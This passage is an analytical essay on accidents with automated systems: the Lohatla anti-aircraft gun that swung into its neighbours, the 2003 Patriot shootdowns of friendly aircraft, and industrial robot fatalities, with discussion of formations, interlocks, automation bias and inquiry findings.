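A row of guns side by side is a sensible formation as long as every gun points forward, because no crew stands in front of another crew's barrels. But a gun that turns to point along the row endangers every crew on that side. The gun at the right-hand end has all seven other crews directly to its left, so its barrel threatens all of them if it stops on that bearing and none of them on almost any other. A gun in the middle has three crews on one side and four on the other, so a single wrong bearing exposes about half of them. If the same fault had occurred in the gun at the left-hand end, the shells would have flown over empty ground, because no crew was to its left.

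At Lohatla the faulty gun stood in the worst of the eight positions. If it had been equally likely to stand in any of them and always swung left, it would have had an average of 3.5 crews, or 14 people, in its path.

The 20-metre gaps between the guns gave no protection. The shells were meant for targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away, and at more than a kilometre a second they would cross the whole 140-metre row in about an eighth of a second. Wider gaps would have made it less likely that a barrel pointing in a random direction pointed at a crew. If a crew takes up a space about four metres across, it fills 11 degrees of the horizon for a gun 20 metres away, but only about one degree at 200 metres. Once a barrel did point down the row, though, wider gaps would hardly have made the crews safer.

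Bending the row changes the severity. A straight line cuts a circle in at most two points, so if the guns stand on an arc, a shot from one of them can pass through the position of only one other. Since crews take up space, the arc has to bend enough to separate them. For guns a distance *s* apart along a circle of radius *R*, two adjacent crews appear, from any other gun on the arc, to be

*θ* = *s* / (2*R*)

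radians apart. With 20-metre gaps and crews four metres across, the two nearest crews stop overlapping when *θ* is about 8.6 degrees, which requires a radius of roughly 67 metres. Eight guns would then fill a third of a circle.

The drawback of the curve is that guns near its ends have a neighbour about 40 degrees from their line of fire. In the straight row, neighbours are 90 degrees away, so a gun must swing further to endanger somebody. Staggering the guns, with every second one 20 metres further back, gives a result between those of the curve and the straight row.

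| Formation of eight guns | Most crews on one bearing from the right-hand gun | Smallest swing that points a gun at a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Straight row | 7 | 90° |
| Every second gun 20 metres back | 3 | 45° |
| A third of a circle | 1 | About 40° |

All this assumes that the gun finishes turning before it fires, as Lekota described. If it fired while turning at 90 degrees a second, one barrel would fire a shell about every ten degrees. That barrel would sweep past a straight row once and probably fire a single shell down it, but on an arc it would have a separate chance of hitting each crew. Averaged over every direction a barrel might point, the number of crews in danger is roughly the same for all three formations, but the straight row concentrates the danger into a few very bad outcomes.

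The row was therefore a poor formation for this fault, though perhaps a reasonable one for others. The gun had just come back from a repair, so even without a change of formation, the crews to its left could have taken cover until it had fired a few rounds safely.

### The dispute over end-stops

Limiting how far the gun could turn would have made the formation much less important. A target area 200 metres wide covers less than eight degrees from 1.5 km away. Stops set 20 degrees to either side would have left the crew plenty of room to aim, and the nearest neighbouring gun would still have been more than 60 degrees outside the arc.

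Richard Young thinks the gun had no such stops. In the week after the accident, he asked in ITWeb whether the guns had fixed arcs of fire and whether electromechanical end-stops enforced them. He suspected "multiple failures", in the software and in the missing safeguards. When the board reported, he told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because the available information suggested the end-stops were missing. Engelbrecht's article does not identify that information. Young thinks end-stops should be standard safety procedure.

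Young ran C2I2, a defence company that worked on the artillery upgrades. He therefore knew the equipment better than most commentators, but he may also have had a commercial interest in where the blame fell. He was wrong to suspect the software. He had also heard that Oerlikon, the gun's original manufacturer, had warned against fully automatic control of this model, and he thought that year-by-year funding had rushed the upgrades. Neither point has much bearing on a gun that was set on manual and had a broken link to its gearbox. His mistake about the software does not weaken his claim about end-stops, because a stop works the same way whatever is turning the gun.

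Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, said that the gun has static safety pins that limit its firing area, in addition to the mechanical pin that broke, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*. If he was right, then either nobody had put those pins in, which would point to the way the army ran its firing range, or they gave way, which would point to the design of the gun. The board and the police both found no human negligence, which fits the second explanation better. But the announced findings do not mention end-stops or static pins, so it is unclear whether the board considered them.

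Its recommendations do not settle the matter either. The board wanted the guns inspected and maintained before anyone trained on them again, and that training done without live ammunition. It also called for a redesign for "safer handling", which could mean adding end-stops or a stronger pin, and for new tests before the army accepted the guns back.

A stop that only blocked the gun's path might not have been enough. The barrels were already clamped, and the gun swung anyway, much as the one on the test range had knocked down its poles. A gun of this type weighs more than six tonnes with its ammunition. The more promising part of Young's proposal is that the end-stops would also cut the gun's power, which would remove whatever was driving it. Cutting the power this way would also reduce the time to correction to the fraction of a second that a switch needs, which no human supervisor could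 match.

### A report that stayed unpublished

The board's full report would probably show whether the end-stops were in place. Lekota had promised parliament that the results would become public, and during his hospital visit he promised a "vigorous and transparent" investigation. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that in December 2007 the soldiers' union was still asking for the findings, to compare them with those of separate investigations by the police and the Labour Department. Three weeks later the board had finished and had discussed its report with the families, but Lekota's spokesman thought the ministry was unlikely to release the whole document, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The public got the summary Lekota gave to reporters on 25 January.

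Lindiwe Sisulu, a later defence minister, confirmed to parliament that the report was complete. She added that, because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked for them. Groenewald again demanded the report's release. Kirsten (2008) did present one small part of the investigation, the technical committee's procedures, to engineers in *Accident investigation*, a poster at a conference of South Africa's state research council.

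An inquest might have revealed the rest, because its hearings are public. In January 2008 the police had handed their file to the local director of public prosecutions, and Engelbrecht expected the director to order an inquest. There appears to be no public record of whether it took place or of its outcome, and no public copy of the board's full report.

The army had stopped firing all its 35 mm guns while it looked for the cause, according to a ministerial reply in parliament reproduced by People's Assembly, a site that follows South African politics. Army Technology, a trade publication, later reported that the army was buying spare parts for the guns. The article blamed the nine deaths on a "design flaw" but did not mention whether anyone had carried out the redesign.

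## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At Lohatla the burst ended before anyone could have intervened. The American soldiers who shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more time, about a minute in one case, as well as screens, radios and permission to hold their fire, but three airmen still died. The launchers and missiles worked, but the software malfunctioned. It classed a British Tornado as one kind of enemy missile and, ten days later, reported another kind where there was only a US Navy F/A-18.

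### How a battery decides to fire

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a truck-mounted control station, and several launchers. Two soldiers sit side by side in the control station and watch the radar picture.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, describes how a Patriot crew engages a target. The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, largely by how it flies, as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile (a rocket that arcs up and falls on its target) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew compare this classification with other information they have and apply the rules on when they may shoot. They can still abort the missile after launch.

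In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery launches only when an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator is "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in a more crowded sky, where software has far more chances to mislabel something. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning it copes badly with ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

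Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and intricate for a person to direct. At the start of the air war against Iraq in 1991, the Patriot batteries' computers decided to fire without any soldier's involvement, according to GulfLINK, a US Defense Department site about that war. Stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars gave the batteries false targets, and units later switched to a manual mode. According to Hawley, the Army still came out of the war with great faith in the automatic mode, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

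### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar site sends out a coded signal, and a transponder in the aircraft replies with the right code. Over Iraq, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and the Tornado also carried the encrypted Mode 4.

A correct reply to an identification friend or foe signal is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software counted a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so a failed transponder made a friendly aircraft more likely to be classified as one.

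The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US defence secretary, concluded that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war. Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the panel could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, ZG710, the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, had just begun to descend. Scott McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives for the runway. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

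The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in service around the world, and a descending jet whose IFF transponder was not responding met all of them. The British board thought the criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq.

Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The board's best explanation was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. It rejected early accounts that blamed the dead airmen for leaving the equipment off.

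Mode 1 might have given the crew another way to identify the aircraft, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes. These normally arrive over a data link from battalion headquarters, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The codes may not have mattered much, since a power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 too. Without the link, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the sky, which probably mattered more. The board thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which McCarthy thinks was too slow for a decision that had to be made in a minute.

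Layout also contributed. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base. The board said the aircraft might have taken another route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the batteries stood and which way their missiles would fly. UPI (2003) reported that the military had set up "airborne highways" over Iraq to stop aircraft from hitting one another, but the air plan did not address the danger from Patriot missiles. The layout at Lohatla had a similar gap, since the row of guns was safe only while every gun pointed forward.

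The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and the malfunction would have ended without any correction by the crew. The board had evidence for this from the aircraft's data recorder. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew believed that a missile was heading for their own radar, in which case waiting could have killed them.

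### The launchers on standby

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders improvised an interlock by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, tracking and selecting targets, but nothing could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, listed American Patriots among his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI. On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down his F/A-18 as he was returning to his aircraft carrier from a mission over central Iraq.

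In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, reconstructed the events from unnamed Army sources. The battery's screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. An officer in the battalion's command centre then ordered the battery to bring up its launchers.

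In Hawley's version the order was "Bring your launchers to ready", and the officer only wanted the battery to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes that the missile, which carries its own seeker for the final approach, looked for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

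The official account differs slightly. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley considers the order to make the launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so Central Command may have been describing the effect of that order.

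The standby rule kept launchers from firing, but making a launcher ready also fired it at any target the software had already selected. If the software had dropped the waiting target whenever a launcher changed state, the crew would have had to select it again, and the commanders might have had their second look.

The Science Board lists a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* identifies the aircraft as an F-16 and adds that pilots were doing their best to avoid the batteries. CBS News called White's death the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, so it apparently blamed the battery for the F-16 incident as well.

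### Whether the radars misled one another

False missiles had been appearing on Patriot screens for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the team that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait.

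Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and a long-standing critic of Patriot, offered an explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing its echo. Suppose that a second radar nearby, of the same type and in the same mode, is tracking the same aircraft. Its pulse also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later. The first radar mistakes this for its own pulse returning from further away, and shows a ghost behind the aircraft at a distance of

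*d* = *c* × Δ*t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and Δ*t* is the delay between the two echoes. For a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, which is Postol's example, the ghost appears 15 km beyond the aircraft. It lies further along the same upward line, so it also seems to be higher. Postol's charts show that for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range Iraqi missile.

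Hawley writes that the false track in the F/A-18 case was later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. According to a report summarised by the Arms Control Association, interference could have contributed because so much electronic equipment was operating on the battlefield. Stray signals had also produced false targets in 1991. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had not foreseen how several batteries could interfere with one another.

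Postol had to estimate where the batteries were, and Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators made their mistake. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can replay what the radars received. Interference probably caused the false track. It could plausibly have come from neighbouring Patriots, but this is unproven.

If Postol is right, the layout not only determined how much harm the malfunction caused but also helped cause it, because the batteries were crowded together and neither radar would have produced the malfunction alone. The ghost targets would also have appeared only in the direction of real aircraft, nearly all of which were friendly.

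### Two errors in two million

Patriot made few errors relative to the number of objects it detected. The Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights during about 30 days of war and up to 62 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American. If every unit had detected every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The real number is unknown, but the Science Board also puts it in the millions. By comparison, only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending.

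Suppose, for illustration, that the software made one such mistake in every million observations. Over two million observations, it would make two on average, and the probability of at least one would be 1 − *e*⁻² ≈ 86%. The table compares other error rates.

| Error rate | Expected false alarms in two million observations | False share of all alarms, given nine real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | About 69% |
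| 1 in 1 million | 2 | About 18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | About 2% |

Because real missiles were so rare, almost one alarm in five would be false even if the system were right 999,999 times in a million, though a crew told of that accuracy would naturally trust the system. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is close to that proportion. Bringing the chance of any false alarm below 10% would have taken an error rate of about one in 19 million.

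The calculation treats errors as independent and assumes a rate that nobody measured. The software's true rate of false labels was probably much higher, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Most of those tracks did no harm, because a crew held fire or the battery had no reason to engage.

The base rate also explains why the British board disliked the broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The Science Board mentions no Iraqi missiles of this kind. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation alarm in the war was false, no matter how good the software was. Designers can lower the error rate by narrowing the criteria, and planners can reduce the number of observations by routing aircraft away from the batteries.

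Each error destroyed one aircraft, and fighters carry one or two people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The mistakes were similar, but about a hundred times as many people died because the aircraft within reach was an airliner.

### Cut off from information

The battery that shot down Tornado ZG710 was isolated from information by a poor radio link. This made matters worse for the Tornado, because the battery's missiles could still reach everything in range. A wrong label hurts nobody if a battery's effects are isolated, meaning that its missiles cannot reach the routes that friendly aircraft use.

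Inside the battery, the steps from label to launch were tightly coupled. The crew had about a minute and had learned to trust the label. Outside information could have loosened this coupling, but the only source left was the Mode 4 reply, which failed. McCarthy points out that operating without the data link was a conscious decision, made because nearby troops needed protection from missiles. The Army accepted the loss of information without further limiting what the battery could shoot.

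The F/A-18 shootdown suggests that reconnecting the battery might not have been enough. Two batteries and a command centre were in contact that night, and all three mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Central Command, each unit's report made the others more confident. Three observers who each err once in a hundred cases, independently of one another, would all be wrong once in a million. If the same interference can mislead all three, they might all be wrong almost once in a hundred. The units needed information from a source with different weaknesses, such as a radar aircraft or the Air Force's flight plans.

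Riggs's sources describe two more occasions when the same battalion saw false missiles and nobody died.

| Occasion | Information from outside | Between label and launch | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 23 March | A slow radio relay | Crew trusted the label and fired within about a minute | 2 |
| White's F/A-18, 2 April | Other Patriot units, making the same mistake | Order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch | 1 |
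| The other F/A-18 in White's flight | An order to launch | Officers about 100 miles further back had time to check the flight data | 0 |
| Fifteen tracks at once, 3 April | None, as contact with the command centre was lost | Officers had authority to fire but distrusted the system | 0 |

In the last row, the battery that had killed White was also cut off, and its screen showed fifteen missiles. The software, the launchers and the aircraft within reach were much the same as the day before, but the officers no longer believed the labels. Neither layout nor anything like intent in the system can explain the difference. People provide slack only if they are willing to doubt the machine, so their trust in it is part of how tightly the system is coupled. This rests on anonymous accounts, with no working recorder to check them against, but it fits what Hawley had been warning about.

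### Trust in the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is mostly that they can't, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever human control the rules require.

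Training made this worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised drills that taught crews to follow procedures by rote instead of thinking critically. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not get the system to reproduce false tracks, so crews could not practise for the problem they were facing.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, sometimes despite contradictory evidence. They treat it partly as an organisation's choice. The Army's practices with Patriot favoured the system, while the US Navy's practices with Aegis, its shipborne air defence system, favoured the human. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and their account of Aegis shows that bias against automation can also cause harm.

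### What the inquiries blamed

The inquiries agreed on most of the facts but drew different lessons from them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command's investigation of the Tornado shootdown blamed the IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had acted within the rules, without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules themselves. It also listed British contributory factors, such as the faulty IFF box and misleading instructions to aircrew. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of failure.

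The Science Board, which examined the war as a whole, rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or death. It blamed the shootdowns on Mode 4, the lack of a shared picture of the sky, and automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. It recommended more operator control and suggested safe return corridors for aircraft.

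Hawley agrees that the automatic mode was a poor fit, but has less faith in the remedy of giving operators more control. That helps only if they have the skill and time to use it, and he calls reliable supervision of such a system an unreasonable expectation. He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He describes the shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, yet accuses the Army of all the "classic sins" of automation. Perrow later reserved the term for accidents in organisations that tried very hard to be safe, and by that standard the shootdowns would hardly qualify.

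McCarthy, a student of Leveson's, looks for missing controls at every level, up to the headquarters in Qatar. Air and land commanders had liaison officers with each other, but the approach procedures still did not account for the batteries. McCarthy worked mainly from the published summaries of the two inquiries, so the thesis adds more reasoning than evidence. Its most useful observation is that nobody could keep friendly aircraft entirely out of Patriot's range, because the aircraft and the batteries had to operate in the same airspace. Planners could only reduce the overlap, for example with corridors and zones where batteries may not fire freely.

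A later article, *Machine Failing*, examines how the Army bought the software. The military usually settles its requirements first and lets operators try the product late, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. This way of buying software might help explain how an order to get ready could also mean an order to fire, though the article is about how accidents arise, not how much harm they do.

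Which of these readings is right affects how to contain the harm. More training and better displays help only if a tired crew uses them in time, whereas a corridor or no-fire zone works even if the crew is not alert. But an enemy missile may also come through the corridor or zone, and crews whose launchers are locked cannot defend themselves. Iraq's short-range missiles took only three to four minutes from launch to impact, according to a timeline that Postol reproduces. Crews could not tell which targets were false, so any delay risked letting a real missile through.

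Nobody seems to have been punished. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order in the F/A-18 case, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the board was judging the officer with hindsight.

### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The system's label for a target could finally no longer lead directly to a launch, but the change seriously weakened defence against ballistic missiles, which Hawley notes often arrive too soon for anyone to obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again in that war. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley was writing in 2017.

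The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching trainees how to question the system's labels. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, Raytheon won a $51.4 million contract change for work, due by the end of 2007, that included kits to improve how the radars classify and identify targets. But courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they were proficient. Hawley reported that similar mistakes continued in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

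In December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg accidentally shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and another of its missiles narrowly missed a second F/A-18 before falling into the water (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both airmen in the lost aircraft survived. Gettysburg carries Aegis, the system that Kahn and colleagues had contrasted with Patriot a month earlier. According to Abraham's *Iran war* (2026), the Navy's inquiry blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the units involved.

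## Deaths and injuries around industrial robots

Unlike aircraft and missile batteries, which have to share the sky, industrial robots can be fenced off from people. Most are jointed arms that stand in one place and repeat fixed movements, and traditional ones cannot detect a person in their way. The fence keeps people out of the *work envelope*, the space the robot's moving parts pass through. In all the deaths that investigators have studied most closely, someone was inside that space while a robot still had power.

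On 21 July 1984, a robot at a die-casting plant in Michigan was lifting metal castings out of a machine, cooling each one in a tank and putting it into a press that trimmed the edges. The 27-step cycle took about a minute. A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience in die-casting entered the robot's working area during the cycle. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him by the chest against a steel pole, and he died five days later.

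Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) describe the case in *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee*, written after a field visit for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety. They mention no fault in the robot, which was running its normal program. The death only just counts as a malfunction, because the operators had programmed every movement the robot made, though nobody intended it to press on a man's chest.

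### The gaps and the pole

Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate guarded the robot, and opening the gate would have stopped it. But there was a 32-inch (81 cm) opening between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48 cm) gap at the other end of the rails. Nobody saw how the operator got in, but he could have climbed the rails or walked through a gap without triggering the interlock. He had an air hose with him, so co-workers thought he might have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold.

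The company had installed the four-inch-thick pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but the pole also created a pinch point behind the robot. NIOSH explained in *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert to employers, that the robot's back end moved outside the arm's working zone and that the operator had apparently assumed the area was safe.

The robot stalled against him but kept pushing, because it was still programmed to complete the movement. The operator of the next machine could not see into the cell, and heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Co-workers then tried several times to move the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held control for programming it, but failed. The director of manufacturing freed the man with a pendant from another robot.

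The force seems to have killed him mainly because it lasted for many minutes. The coroner saw no signs of crushing, X-rays showed no damage to his bones or internal organs, and he died of brain damage after his heart and breathing had stopped. His family did not agree to an autopsy, so the full extent of his injuries is unknown. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that reverses a robot when it meets an obstruction, which one American manufacturer had already developed. Such software might well have saved him even with the pole in place.

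They also advised against using such poles at all. In its alert about a year earlier, NIOSH had asked only for barriers to keep people from getting between a robot and a post. The stronger advice seems right here, because the pole made an ordinary movement deadly while guarding against a fault that never happened.

### Four deaths in Japan

Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. A repairman climbed a safety fence around a running robot, which pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, and the robot squeezed him to death. A third man stepped between a robot and an industrial planer, restarted the robot before he was fully clear, and was crushed against the planer. The fourth man was still within reach of a welding robot when somebody started it, and it pushed him into the fixture that held the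 parts.

They found that all five deaths had five features in common:

- The victims had experience and training with robots.
- They went in to put right something they thought was wrong.
- They broke or bypassed a safety measure, whether or not they meant to.
- The robot struck them from behind.
- It pushed or crushed them against another piece of equipment.

The short summaries of the Japanese cases do not support every item. It is hard to see, for example, what safety measure the fourth victim broke, since a colleague started the robot. The last feature matters most for severity. A robot arm that hits somebody in an open space may knock them away, but the same arm can crush a victim who has a grinding machine behind them. Sanderson and colleagues thought the pattern might predict future deaths, though they had only five cases.

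### Whether the worker was to blame

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the major factor in the Michigan death may have been the man's own behaviour. Three weeks earlier, he had finished a week's training with the robot's manufacturer that warned against entering the envelope while the robot was running. Fellow workers had seen him do it before and had told him not to. Sanderson and colleagues wondered whether boredom played a part, or a habit of treating the robot as a teammate, since he had nicknamed it "Robby".

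The worker would have lived if he had obeyed the rule, so his behaviour was a cause of his death. But he had entered the envelope before and come out unhurt, so the same behaviour cannot explain why the last visit was fatal. His behaviour put him within reach of the robot, and the pole and the steady pressure made that fatal. He could not have weighed the danger properly, because neither he nor the managers had recognised the pinch point.

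Rule-breaking was not a leading factor in the early statistics either. Sanderson and colleagues called unauthorised entry an important factor in 18 robot accidents in a 1977 Japanese survey, but CDC, apparently citing the same survey, put its share at 11.2%, which would be about two of the 18. In Sweden the share was 5.1%. In both countries, more injuries happened while people were programming or repairing robots than at any other time.

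The investigators' recommendations were also more even-handed than their verdict. In its alert, NIOSH put changes to the robot's surroundings ahead of training and supervision, and the company responded by replacing the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband alleged in a lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, that a robot from a neighbouring section took her by surprise and crushed her head. His description suggests that the robot broke out of its cell. The best account of what happened is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), a pretrial ruling on motions by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. The judge did not decide disputed facts, but the two sides agreed on the most likely course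 of events.

The assembly line made trailer hitches for pickup trucks in a row of six enclosed zones. Retractable walls separated the zones and were partly lowered during production so that robots could pass parts over them. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped, the walls rose to close it off, and the other zones kept running. The worker then had to put a lock on the open door to keep it from closing.

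That day a robot in zone 150 reached over the wall into zone 140 to collect a hitch. The hitch was misaligned, so the robot could not pick it up and stopped, stretched across the wall. Holbrook powered down zone 150 and went in. The wall between the two zones should have risen, but the robot was resting on it. To steer the robot free with its teach pendant, she had to stand in zone 140. The rules required her to leave zone 150, walk round to zone 140's door and request entry again. Instead she climbed over the wall, which was only 37 inches (94 cm) higher than a platform in front of it.

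Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side, towards zone 130, was still down. Sensors in zone 140 detected whether its fixtures held a hitch, but if a part shifted by four millimetres, they could register the fixture as empty. This apparently happened after Holbrook moved the robot, though the judge wrote that the exact events are unclear. A robot from zone 130 brought in the next hitch, as it did every cycle, and crushed her head against the hitch already there.

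The robot crossed from the next zone, but it did this in normal operation. Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a timeline of the case, refers to a "faulty robot", but the only support for this in the court's account is the probable sensor error. The interlock was the more serious weakness. It protected one zone at a time, although the robots reached from each zone into the next, and the jam Holbrook had come to fix had also disabled one of the walls.

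Within hours of her death, the line had new programming that shut down every zone when anyone opened any door. The judge noted that the change may have covered only most of the zones, but it did cover these three. With that change, opening the door to zone 150 would have stopped the robot that killed her, regardless of the rules she broke afterwards. However, every small repair would now halt the other zones too.

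Prodomax, which had designed the line, argued that nobody could have foreseen a worker climbing the wall. The judge disagreed, because Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing that way even when lowered. The judge dismissed another defendant and let the product liability claims against Prodomax continue. According to Food Manufacturing, safety inspectors had already fined Holbrook's employer $7,000 because it wasn't using lockout, the procedure of cutting a machine's power and locking it off, when she went in. Regulators blamed the company, while according to the court papers an employee ignored a mandatory procedure. Both accounts may be right.

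### Counting the deaths

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of work deaths for words like "robot", "autonomous" and "driverless", and read each record to check that a robot was really involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them (83%), and in 32 of the 41 (78%) the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four (59%) happened during maintenance.

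In 25 of the 41 deaths, a machine caught or compressed the victim, which fits the pattern Sanderson and colleagues had seen in five cases. Another five people died after being struck. Layne also mentions an earlier death, at an American car plant in 1979, which the NIOSH investigators of 1984 evidently did not know about. A robot arm hit a worker and kept operating, and nobody found the body for 30 minutes.

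In October 2017 NIOSH announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who works at the same institute, later found 20 fewer deaths despite covering two more years. According to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), the 61 deaths came from the same census Layne used, so the two counts probably defined robot-related deaths differently. NIOSH does not seem to have explained the difference publicly.

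One reason may be that Layne excluded records that used the word "robot" only in passing, for example in a description of the victim's usual duties. This must have removed at least 20 of the original 61. Keywords can easily mislead. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list from the federal workplace safety regulator, includes 20 accidents filed under "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. In one, a worker died of natural causes, and in another, a worker was burned when a wrench touched a live electrical part. Six of the eight other deaths on the list have titles that mention crushing or being caught between things.

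NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives the figure as 41. Layne thinks this is too low, because some records describe a robot without using any of his search terms and the older ones are often brief. The lack of detail also affects his percentages. Records mention maintenance in 42% of deaths from the first half of the period and 73% from the second half. The later records are more detailed, so the higher share is probably closer to the truth.

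### Injuries that did not kill

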